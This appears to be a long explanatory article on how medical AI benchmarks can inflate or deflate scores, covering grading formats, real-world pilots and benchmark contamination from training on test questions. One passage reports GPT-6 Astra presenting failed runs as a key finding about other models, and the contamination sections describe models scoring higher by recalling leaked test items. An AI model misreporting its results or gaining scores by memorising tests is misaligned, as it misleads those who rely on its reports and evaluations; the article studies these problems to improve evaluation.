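**Grading free-text answers against a single key can mark valid answers wrong.** A multiple-choice key only has to be the best of four or five options, but a free-text question may have other reasonable answers. If a question asks for the next step in treating a patient and the key is "order a CT scan", a model that asks for a blood test first would be marked wrong, though that may be good practice in many hospitals. In the Polish study, a senior physician reviewed disagreements between experts and the model grader and found answers that addressed a valid reading of the question, but not the one the original options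 implied.

The grading doesn't seem to have been too harsh. The Polish grader accepted 270 of 743 answers, while the experts accepted 220. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, a veterinarian agreed with all 25 randomly sampled rejections. A sample that small could miss an error rate of up to about 11%, which would lower the score by 5 or 6 points. The veterinarian could also see the answer key, which makes it harder to notice when a different answer is just as good.

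**Exact matching punishes partial knowledge.** In the multiple-statements alteration, a model earns credit only if its list is exactly right. With five statements there are 31 possible lists, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 20% in the original format. That alone lowers the score of any model that guesses. On the Polish final exam for medical graduates, Qwen3.5-122B fell from 84.0% to 62.8% on these questions. The usual correction for guessing is

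(score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for chance changes the two scores to 80.0% and 61.6%, so the lower chance rate explains only about 3 points of the 21-point gap. The all-or-nothing rule probably matters more. A model that judged each of five statements correctly 91% of the time, independently, would get all five right in about 62% of questions, close to the 62.8% score.

Whether that rule is too strict depends on the work. A pharmacist who misses one of five drug interactions has made a dangerous mistake, while a student who recalls four of five facts about a disease has done well.

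**Restricting the output format can lower the score.** Gemma-3-12B fell from 57.7% to 2.6% on the multiple-statements questions from the same Polish exam. Gemma-3-27B scored 43.4% on them, and Gemma-3-12B scored 41.3% on the English version. The more likely cause is how the test collected the answers, because a model that understood so little Polish would not have reached 57.7% with the original options. Lasik and colleagues restricted the output to the statement numbers, and report that some models, which encode numbers in an unusual way, responded with long multi-digit numbers. They dropped the restriction where they found this problem, but Gemma-3-12B's score near the chance rate suggests that something similar still affected some results.

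**Removing the best answer can leave another acceptable one.** Many medical questions ask for the best option, not the only correct one. If the best drug is removed from the list, the second-best may be what a doctor would prescribe when the first is out of stock. A model that chooses it gets no credit, because the answer key now counts every listed drug as wrong.

Multiple choice can also deflate a score. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the test forced the chatbot to reply with a letter from A to D and kept it from asking clarifying questions, which is not how people use it. They tested five models on 17 scenarios and attribute the failures to the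 format. Seventeen scenarios are few for a conclusion as broad as their title, but the objection is sound. If a patient writes "my chest feels tight", a good nurse would ask several questions before deciding how urgent the case is.

### Removing the evidence and keeping the options

Another kind of test avoids most of these disputes by removing the information a question depends on and leaving the options and answer key unchanged. Without that information, a model with no other clues should score at the chance rate. Any score above that comes from the options, the remaining text or memory.

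Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this with medical images in *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the stress tests in June 2026, but the figures here come from the preprint. They tested six models, all since superseded, on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) and *JAMA*. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash.

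Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *NEJM* questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged that most *JAMA* questions can be answered from the text, so the small drop doesn't have to mean that the model cheated. But a high score on these questions is weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

The clearer test used 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many ask only "What is the diagnosis?" and offer five options, so random guessing would get about 20% of them right.

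| Model | Without image | Distance from chance, in points | With image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7% | +17.7 | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | +17.1 | 67.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 37.7% | +17.7 | 61.7% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 33.7% | +13.7 | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | −16.6 | 46.3% |

Four of the five models scored 14 to 18 points above chance with no image. GPT-4o, the most cautious of the five, scored far below chance. It often declined to answer, as a doctor should without the scan, but the scoring gave no credit for declining.

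Gu and colleagues then replaced the wrong options, one at a time, with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell steadily, reaching chance (20%) when all four wrong options were new. The right answer was still on the list, so the model's advantage had come from the original options as a set, not from the right answer alone. The model may have inferred from the set what the question was about, or remembered the set from a copy online, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

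When GPT-5 was given the image, the same replacement of wrong options raised its score from 66.3% to 90.9%. The model and images were the same, and the 25-point gain came entirely from wrong options that were easier to rule out. A multiple-choice score therefore depends heavily on the quality of the distractors, which alone can make scores on two suites on the same topic differ by this much.

Other results in the study are weaker than its title suggests. GPT-5's score without the image fell 5.7 points when the options were shuffled, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that the model relies on the position of answers. But that drop is only 10 questions out of 175, o4-mini's score did not change, and GPT-5's score with the image rose 4.6 points after the same shuffle. Gu and colleagues name random variation as one possible reason for the rise, and it could also explain the drop.

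Gu and colleagues also took 40 questions and swapped the image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, so it still followed the new image about half the time. They interpret the drop as a failure to use the new image, but a model that ignored it would have kept choosing the old answer and scored close to zero. Some of the remaining errors may come from harder images, as they acknowledge.

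### Separating inflation from deflation

The image tests show that answer options can inflate a model's score, though the tests used unusual questions and older models. They don't show how much of the 31-point fall in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study comes from this inflation. A builder could measure that share for a new suite with a few additions to the same experiment.

Before any model is tested, clinicians should read the questions without their answer options, remove those that no longer make sense, and list every answer they would accept for the rest. Other clinicians should then take the test in both formats. Nananukul and Kejriwal compare models with human experts only in multiple choice, so we don't know how far doctors' scores would fall on the same questions without the options. If doctors also lost 25 points, most of the models' loss would come from the format rather than from a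 weakness specific to the models.

Clinicians who can't see the answer key should judge a random sample of the rejected free-text answers. If they found 30% of them medically acceptable, the free-text score would rise from 50.9% to 50.9 + 0.3 × 49.1 = 65.6%, and the gap to the multiple-choice score would shrink from 31 points to 17. Those 17 points would be a fair estimate of how much the answer options raise the score.

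Multiple-choice items also need to be checked for options that reveal the answer. The builder can give several models the options without the question and tell them to guess. If five models all pick the right answer to a four-option item, the options almost certainly give it away, since five independent blind guesses would all be right only about once in 1,000 items. Such an item needs new wrong options.

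The right format depends on the task. Some tasks involve choosing from a list. A nurse in an emergency department assigns one of a few urgency levels, and a billing clerk picks a code from a catalogue. For those tasks the suite should offer the full list, since choosing among thousands of billing codes is much harder than choosing among four. Doctors who ask a chatbot what might be wrong with a patient don't supply four candidates, so a suite meant to measure performance on that task should use free text. If the budget doesn't allow free text for the whole suite, the builder can convert a random sample of a few hundred multiple-choice items to free text, grade them carefully, and publish that score next to the multiple-choice score on the same items.

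## Do scores on written questions predict performance in real work?

Written questions, even free-text ones, leave out three abilities needed in real work: finding missing information, working with a person, and acting over many steps in records and software. A question about a man with a swollen toe already includes the findings from his exam and joint fluid test. In a clinic, the model might get only the message "my foot is killing me" and have to ask for the rest. The man might forget to mention his kidney disease, or read the advice and ignore it. To prescribe anything, the model would have to open his record, check his other drugs and enter an order.

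Where researchers have measured both, scores on written questions have poorly predicted performance in real work. Most of these measurements used models from 2024 and 2025, and the size of the gap between the two depends heavily on how the researchers measured it.

### Knowledge tests and practice tests

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 39 medical benchmarks from 2017 to 2025. Of these, 21 test knowledge, mostly with exam questions, 15 test practice with clinical scenarios, conversations or patient records, and 3 test both. The best models scored 84–90% on the knowledge tests and 45–69% on the practice tests. Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are misleading evidence of clinical competence.

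The conclusion is probably right, but the review is weak evidence for the size of the gap. Gong and colleagues report a gap of 39 to 45 points, the result of subtracting the lowest practice score (45) from both ends of the knowledge range. Subtracting the highest practice score (69) gives 15 to 21 points. Their detailed table also includes knowledge scores below the headline range, such as 78.6% on MedQA and 69.2% on a Spanish licensing exam.

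The practice scores also come from different models doing very different things.

| Practice test | What the model does | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiagnosisArena | Diagnoses 1,113 difficult cases from medical journals | 45.8% | o3-mini |
| HealthBench | Replies in 5,000 health conversations, with partial credit from a rubric | 60% | o3 |
| MedAgentBench | Completes 300 tasks in a simulated hospital records system | 69.7% | Claude 3.5 |

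Practising physicians averaged 20% on the DiagnosisArena cases, so the model's 45.8% reflects the difficulty of the cases more than poor clinical skill. Gong and colleagues have low certainty in comparisons between benchmarks, although their conclusion calls the gap "definitive evidence".

Their most alarming figure, 40–50% accuracy on safety, doesn't match its source, CSEDB, a set of 2,069 open-ended questions from a Chinese team. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average safety score of 54.7% for the six models tested on it. Like many "practice" tests, CSEDB consists of written questions, so a low score on it can't show how well a model gathers information or uses software.

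A better comparison keeps the cases the same and changes only how the model gets the facts. Gong and colleagues describe an experiment by Johri and colleagues in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on finished case descriptions to 62.7% when the model had to hold a conversation with the patient. The 19-point drop is a reasonable estimate of how much accuracy that generation of models lost when they had to find the information themselves.

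### When people use the model

A real patient is harder to work with than a simulated one. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that each scenario might point to.

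The participants imagined they were the patient. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions that led them to it. This gave 600 answers per group. The team also gave each scenario directly to the models 60 times.

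| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

In all three chatbot groups, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

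On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario and in 69% when they had to get it from a participant. Most of this 26-point drop probably comes from missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message gave only part of the scenario. Only seven of those 16 participants added symptoms later.

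The score fell by at least another 34 points between the chatbot's replies and the participant's final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants' own lists were only slightly better, with 38.7% relevant, so they had little success in picking out the good suggestions. The models also made this harder by giving inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

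Some of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models listed more conditions when working alone, their 95% overstates their advantage. The participants were also not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better, or take the advice more seriously, than someone paid £2.25 to read about one.

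Bean and colleagues then checked whether written questions would have predicted these results. They compared each model's score on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios with the results of the people who used it. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

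The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the difference in level. If the 236 questions divide evenly, each scenario has about 24, and a score of 80% on 24 questions has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. That much noise would hide a moderate relationship. Three models are also too few to show whether models with higher exam scores help people more.

Simulated participants were a poor substitute for real ones. A second language model played the patient in 300 conversations, and these simulated patients chose the right course of action in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both well above the real participants' rates. They were also far too uniform, since in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Their results weakly predicted which courses of action real participants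 would get right and did not predict which conditions they would name.

A builder who uses simulated patients should therefore make them less helpful. They could leave out symptoms as often as real people do, misremember a drug's name, or ask only "could this be stress?", as some of Bean's participants did. The builder should compare a sample of the simulated conversations with real ones before trusting the score.

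### Are the results out of date?

The obvious objection to this experiment is that its data were collected between August and October 2024, and all three models have long been superseded. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better.

How much the objection matters depends on the task. The models alone already named relevant conditions correctly 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could add at most 5 percentage points. Any large improvement would have to come from asking better questions and explaining the answer more clearly. Newer models may well be better at both, but a multiple-choice test wouldn't measure that. The models alone chose the right course of action only 56% of the time on average, so a more knowledgeable model could help a lot with that task.

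The 2024 figures are therefore a poor estimate of how well people do with current chatbots. They are still good evidence that a high score on written questions doesn't guarantee a good result for the user, because these models scored high and their users did no better than people without a chatbot.

Doctors don't automatically use a model well either. Gong and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' clinical reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did better than the physicians. Bean and colleagues cite similar results for radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI help. A suite that tests only the model will overestimate what a doctor and the model achieve together if the doctor rejects good suggestions, and underestimate it if the doctor catches the model's mistakes.

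### Acting over many steps

If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and never notices its own errors, it completes a 20-step task correctly only 0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 67% of the time. A model can therefore be almost perfect on single questions and still fail a third of tasks this long. Good agents do better than this formula predicts because they can catch and repair mistakes.

The ranking of models can change too. In the InclusionMed tests, OpenAI's models led on written clinical conversations, while Anthropic's and Google's completed more cases in a simulated records system.

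A test that checks only the final answer can also inflate an agent's score. Suppose two agents get full marks for correctly diagnosing a blood clot in a patient's lung. One reads the record, sees that the patient has severe kidney disease, and chooses a scan that doesn't need contrast dye. The other never opens the record, and orders a dozen unnecessary blood tests and a scan with dye that could harm the patient's kidneys.

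*How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026), a perspective article in *PLOS Medicine*, calls for benchmarks that assess clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and the careful use of resources, as well as the final output.

- **Reasoning.** Record what the agent had read when it committed to a diagnosis, and have clinicians judge whether that evidence was enough. The log of what the agent opened and ordered is better evidence than its own explanation, which it may have composed afterwards.
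- **Safety of the process.** Before the test, clinicians list the actions that would endanger each patient, such as giving a drug to which the patient is allergic. The builder counts every such action, even if no harm would have followed in that case.
- **Use of resources.** Record the number and cost of tests, the time to a decision, and how often a member of staff had to step in.

The builder should report safety separately rather than averaging it into the overall score. If an agent gets 70 of 100 cases right but takes a dangerous step in 12 of those 70, the builder should report both the 70 correct answers and the 58 safe successes.

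These measures can also deflate a score if the builder applies them too strictly. There are usually several good ways to investigate a patient, so marking down every departure from one doctor's sequence of steps would penalize sound medicine. A fairer method is to give the same cases to several doctors and flag an agent only if its costs fall well outside their range.

CSEDB weights its criteria by harm, though it tests only written answers. Wang and colleagues gave each of its 30 criteria a weight from 1 to 5, with 5 for errors that could be immediately fatal. Seventeen criteria cover safety and 13 cover effectiveness, such as correct diagnosis and following guidelines. The safety criteria carry 69 of the 103 weight points, or two thirds of the total score. The six models averaged 54.7% on safety and 62.3% on effectiveness, and their performance dropped by 13.3% in high-risk scenarios. The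 best model by a wide margin was MedGPT from Medlinker, which also employs some of the benchmark's developers, so outsiders need to confirm its lead.

### A case from outside medicine

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark results into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group also gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. The October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, had 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

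In that round, two models with similar index scores did equally well on the work tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Both scored 65% on the work tasks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November 2026, Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the six, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard for employees.

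Although the two models tied on the work tasks in October, one may still be better at the work, since a few tasks can move an average a long way. If the difference between the models' scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the comparison could easily miss a real gap of 10 points.

The index may also hide differences that matter for this work. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on mathematics benchmarks but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. A lead in mathematics is of little use to an employer who needs code and charts, so the scores for each field are a better guide than the total.

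The work score is also hard to interpret. A score of 65% means that the output met 65% of the criteria on a rubric, and Hong and colleagues stress that every such task would still count as failed, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. This early mistake made the conclusion wrong, though much of the remaining work may have earned credit.

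Scores are much lower when only acceptable work counts. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video editing, on which human judges rate an agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared. These rates can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's results because the tasks differ. Still, a builder should decide early whether the suite is meant to predict partly useful drafts or finished work.

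Epoch AI's test can also understate model performance. Its staff removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and they now partly automate that step. If the model averages 65% on 11 tasks and would score 100% on the removed one, it would average about 68% over all 12. As with the benchmarks that the InclusionMed team dropped, the solved task should still count in the total.

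### Comparing the suite with a pilot

A builder can test directly whether a suite predicts real performance by running a pilot and comparing its results with the suite's scores. By 2025 few researchers in medicine had come close to doing this. Gong and colleagues cite one review in which only 5% of 761 evaluation studies used data from real patient care, and another that found just four peer-reviewed studies of language models in clinical use.

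Bean and colleagues' experiment is a useful template because it has test scores, results with real users and a control group. A clinic could adapt it in two stages. In the first, often called shadow mode, the model receives real cases but staff never see its answers, so nothing changes for patients. Clinicians later grade those answers by the suite's criteria. In the second stage, the clinic randomly assigns cases to staff with or without the model, and clinicians grade the decisions without knowing which staff used it. The table shows invented results.

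| What the clinic measures | Share of cases handled well |
|---|---|
| Model on the suite | 80% |
| Model alone on real cases | 70% |
| Staff with the model | 64% |
| Staff without the model | 60% |

The suite's score is 10 points higher than the model's own performance in the clinic. The cause could be poor coverage, a lenient grader or messy real records, and the builder can look for it by comparing the suite's items with the cases the model failed there. The clinic gains 4 points from using the model, which nobody could have calculated from the 80% score.

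A pilot must be large to detect a small benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 64%, the clinic needs about 2,300 cases in each group, and more if each doctor handles many of them. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% takes about 350 per group. Shadow mode takes far fewer resources because it needs no control group.

Comparing totals shows whether the suite's scores are too high or too low overall, but it is harder to establish whether the suite ranks models correctly. If a pilot includes three models, a useless suite would still put them in the right order one time in six. Clinics also tend to try only models with high scores, and among models that score 86%, 87% and 88%, even a good suite will seem to predict nothing. Including one clearly weaker model in shadow mode, where it can't hurt anyone, makes it easier to tell whether the suite's ranking is right.

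The builder can also use the pilot to compare scores for each type of task. If the model scores 20 points higher on referral letters than on treatment plans in the suite, it should also do better on letters in the clinic. To measure this, the builder plots the pilot result against the suite score for every type and fits a straight line. A slope of 1 means that a 10-point difference in the suite corresponds to a 10-point difference in the clinic, and a slope of 0 means that differences in the suite don't predict differences in the clinic.

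Noise in the suite's scores makes the slope look smaller than it is. On average, the observed slope is the true slope multiplied by

*V* / (*V* + *E*)

where *V* is the variance of the true scores across types of task and *E* is the variance due to sampling noise. If true scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points and each type has only 24 questions, the noise has a standard deviation of about 8 points. The factor is then 100 / (100 + 64) = 0.61, so a suite that predicts perfectly would show a slope of about 0.6. Before dismissing a suite because of a weak slope, the builder should check how many items stand behind each score.

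A pilot's result holds for the models, staff and patients that took part. When a new model comes out, the builder can rerun the suite quickly, but the 10-point correction from the old pilot may no longer apply. The new model may have been trained on more of the suite's questions, which would raise its score without improving its performance in the clinic. The builder can check the correction with little work by repeating the shadow stage on a few hundred recent cases.

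## How much does the score rise if the model was trained on the test questions?

When researchers deliberately added test questions to models' training data, scores rose by more than 50 points in some cases and by almost nothing in others.

Three quantities explain most of that range. Let *c* be the share of items that leaked into training, *p* the share of those items that the model would have got right anyway, and *r* the share of its remaining misses that the leak turns into right answers. Then

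gain = *c* × *r* × (1 − *p*)

If half of the test items leaked and training on them fixes 60% of the misses on those items, a model that would have scored 80% gains 6 points, and one that would have scored 30% gains 21. This calculation assumes that training on the leaked items doesn't help the model answer the others, which isn't always true.

### How test questions reach a model

People usually worry about web text. Developers first train a model on trillions of words, mostly from the internet (pretraining), and someone may have posted the gout question and its answer on a revision site. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared 13 test sets with the pretraining text of Llama 1, an early Meta model. In eight of them, more than half of the items overlapped with that text on average.

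However, test questions may enter the training data mainly through specialised collections rather than ordinary web pages. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) searched the training data of the open model OLMo-2 for a run of 15 words from the middle of each problem in a mathematics benchmark. It found 183 of the 346 problems (53%), but only 8% in general web text. Most of the other matches were in specialised mathematics data. Medical items are probably most at risk from collections of medical text and exam questions.

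After pretraining, developers train the model on smaller datasets, through fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and earns a reward for correct answers. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, in the reinforcement-learning data of the open model Olmo 3, even though Olmo 3's developers had filtered their data. They have since fixed the error.

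Builders of domain suites can leak test questions into the training data themselves. *The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026) describes a team that found 39 of 176 test questions on which its model did badly, then wrote training examples to correct those weaknesses. An audit later found 20 of the 176 questions in the new training data, three of them word for word. The team estimates that this raised the score by 6 points, but the estimate comes from comparing two different test sets, one with only 32 decisive results, so the difference could easily be noise.

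A model can also inherit an advantage from another model. Developers often train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which is called distillation. According to *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a teacher trained on a benchmark can pass on some of its advantage even through outputs unrelated to the benchmark, such as lists of numbers, so a filter on the student's training data would find nothing to remove.

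A model with web access can find the answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of contamination: search results whose URLs reveal the benchmark's name, pages that give context for the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer.

Search raises the score only while the model has internet access. The gain from copies of the test questions in early pretraining data tends to fade, because the developer trains the model on so much other text afterwards. The gain from copies in fine-tuning data lasts longer because less training follows, and the same should be true of answers from a teacher model.

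### Planting questions in pretraining

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained small models from scratch on text with multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks scattered through it, repeated 4 to 144 times. They compared accuracy on these questions with accuracy on 10,000 others that they kept out of the training text. The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, the amount a common rule recommends.

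| Model size | Questions kept out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Larger models gained more from a few copies of the test questions in their training text. With four copies, the smallest model correctly answered about 10% of the questions it would otherwise have missed, and the largest about a third. One copy of 10,000 questions made up only about 0.003% of the 774-million-parameter model's training text.

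Developers now usually train models for much longer than the rule recommends, and the gain then shrinks. Bordt and colleagues planted questions early in the training of the smallest model and continued with new text. After five times the recommended amount of further training, the model did no better on the planted questions than on the others, even with 144 copies of a question. When they instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained.

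They found the same fading in OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Inserting four copies of each question from four benchmarks partway through training raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every training step. The share of an update made at step *t* that is still present at step *T* is

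(1 − *γ*<sub>*t*+1</sub>*λ*) × (1 − *γ*<sub>*t*+2</sub>*λ*) × … × (1 − *γ*<sub>*T*</sub>*λ*)

where *γ* is the learning rate at each step and *λ* the strength of the decay. If *γλ* is 0.00003, about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps. The models forgot the planted questions even faster than this. From the formula, Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, and OLMo-7B the first 40%.

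Leaks during pretraining can still raise scores. Questions spread evenly through training had a stronger effect than questions bunched at the beginning or end, and a popular benchmark probably appears throughout a web collection. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) spread copies evenly through the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which used about seven times the recommended amount of text. The model scored about 1 point higher on questions with 4 copies and 19 points higher on those with 144. In *Hubble* (2025), another set of models with planted questions, a single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks.

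### Adding the benchmarks to fine-tuning data

In the best-known result on late exposure, adding the benchmarks to the fine-tuning data raised a model's average score on them by 10.8 percentage points. Wang, Li and colleagues (October 2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions to reasoning problems. The model averaged 42.5% on six hard mathematics and science benchmarks when trained on clean data alone, and 53.3% when those benchmarks were added to the data.

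The 10.8-point difference probably understates the effect of the leak, because the contaminated model trained on less clean data. It trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks, while the clean model trained on 15,000 examples. A model trained on 10,000 clean examples alone averaged only 38.4%, about 15 points below the contaminated model.

A better-controlled comparison in the same paper keeps the 10,000 clean examples fixed and adds three copies of half of each benchmark's questions. The average score rose 8.8 points, from 38.4% to 47.2%, with gains of 6.5 to 11.7 points on individual benchmarks. The solutions came from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, so some of this gain may come from learning from good examples rather than recalling particular answers.

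The gain also varied between models after similar training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned finished reasoning models on half of the test questions and nothing else. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose only from 54.4% to 57.1%.

### Reworded questions

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for what they call semantic duplicates, training examples that look different from a test item but teach the model how to solve it. They found at least one in Olmo 3's training data for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems. Together, the filters that developers commonly use removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1% of the MBPP ones.

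They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about long stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, about as much as after training on exact copies. The leak also raised the score on items that had no copy in the training data, an effect the simple formula leaves out.

Three models gained 10 to 11 points on the other half when their 10,000 training examples included four reworded versions of each leaked item, a dose meant to be realistic. It may not be realistic for MuSR, because Spiesberger and colleagues estimated it from MBPP, whose tasks, such as flattening a nested list, often appear in ordinary code. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR. They also included reworded versions of 125 items at once, so MuSR-like stories made up 5% of the training data.

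It is also debatable whether such a gain is inflation. Training on reworded MBPP items raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different coding test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model became better at short programming tasks in general. In the MuSR experiments, the score on a related benchmark stayed flat, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it throughout, which makes that benchmark a poor check for general improvement.

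Training inflates a domain suite's score only by the part of the gain that doesn't carry over to real tasks in that domain. If training on thousands of discharge letters makes a model write better discharge letters, its score and its performance in the clinic both rise, so the score isn't inflated. The same applies to facts. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, found that models trained on documents about invented events became better at answering questions about those events. A medical model that has learned a treatment guideline this way deserves credit for knowing it.

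### Why overlap isn't the same as gain

A search of the training data shows which items overlap with it, but not how many points the overlap added. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports heavy overlap for the reading test SQuAD and the mathematics test MATH at the most sensitive search settings, but no gain in score. SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a passage can match the training text even if the question never appeared there.

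The gap between a model's scores on leaked and clean items is not a reliable measure of how much the leak raised its score, because the two groups may differ in difficulty. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) compared the two groups on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. The models averaged 45.8% on clean items and 50.1% on items that had leaked with their answers, but Mistral 7B did slightly worse on the leaked items (46.1% against 47.2%). The leak is unlikely to have lowered Mistral's score, so the leaked items may have been harder for it.

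In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) removes this difficulty by deciding which items leak. He wrote 2,048 new tasks, each a database query or a short Python function with one value missing. The model sees four possible values and a code. A private list links each code to the right value, so nobody can work out the answer from the task alone.

Singh then split the tasks into two halves and trained two add-ons for each model, one on the private list for each half. Every task therefore has one score from an add-on that saw its answer and one from an add-on that didn't. Because both scores are for the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the difference between them is the effect of the leak on that task.

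Without the leak, the models scored about 25%, the chance rate. With it, Mistral 7B gained 3.2 points on the database tasks and 7.2 on the Python tasks, while Gemma 4 31B gained 10.7 and 4.3. All four gains are statistically significant and amount to between 4% and 14% of the 75 points available above chance.

These figures can't serve as a general correction for leaked benchmarks. Singh repeated each answer 32 times in each of two formats, then ran the add-ons at 28% to 44% of full strength, and different choices would have given different gains. The tasks are also an extreme case, because the model can't solve them without the leak. Singh limits the result to this kind of controlled exposure.

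When Singh reworded the tasks or renamed their tables and fields, most of the gain remained, and scores still rose by 2.8 to 10.3 points. But every version kept the same code, which the model had learned to link to the answer. A medical question has no such code, so rewording it may remove more of the gain.

### Base models that write out the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) contains some of the most direct evidence of leaks in current models. The researchers tested four base models, meaning models straight after pretraining, on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. A base model normally continues by inventing more questions in the same style, but some of the four wrote out other questions from the same test set, in order, with their options and correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base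 also reproduced a spelling mistake from one of the original problems.

The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options and the reference answer, disregarding differences in capitalization and spacing. They then calculated an "Anti-Hack" score by marking every leaked item wrong and keeping it in the total.

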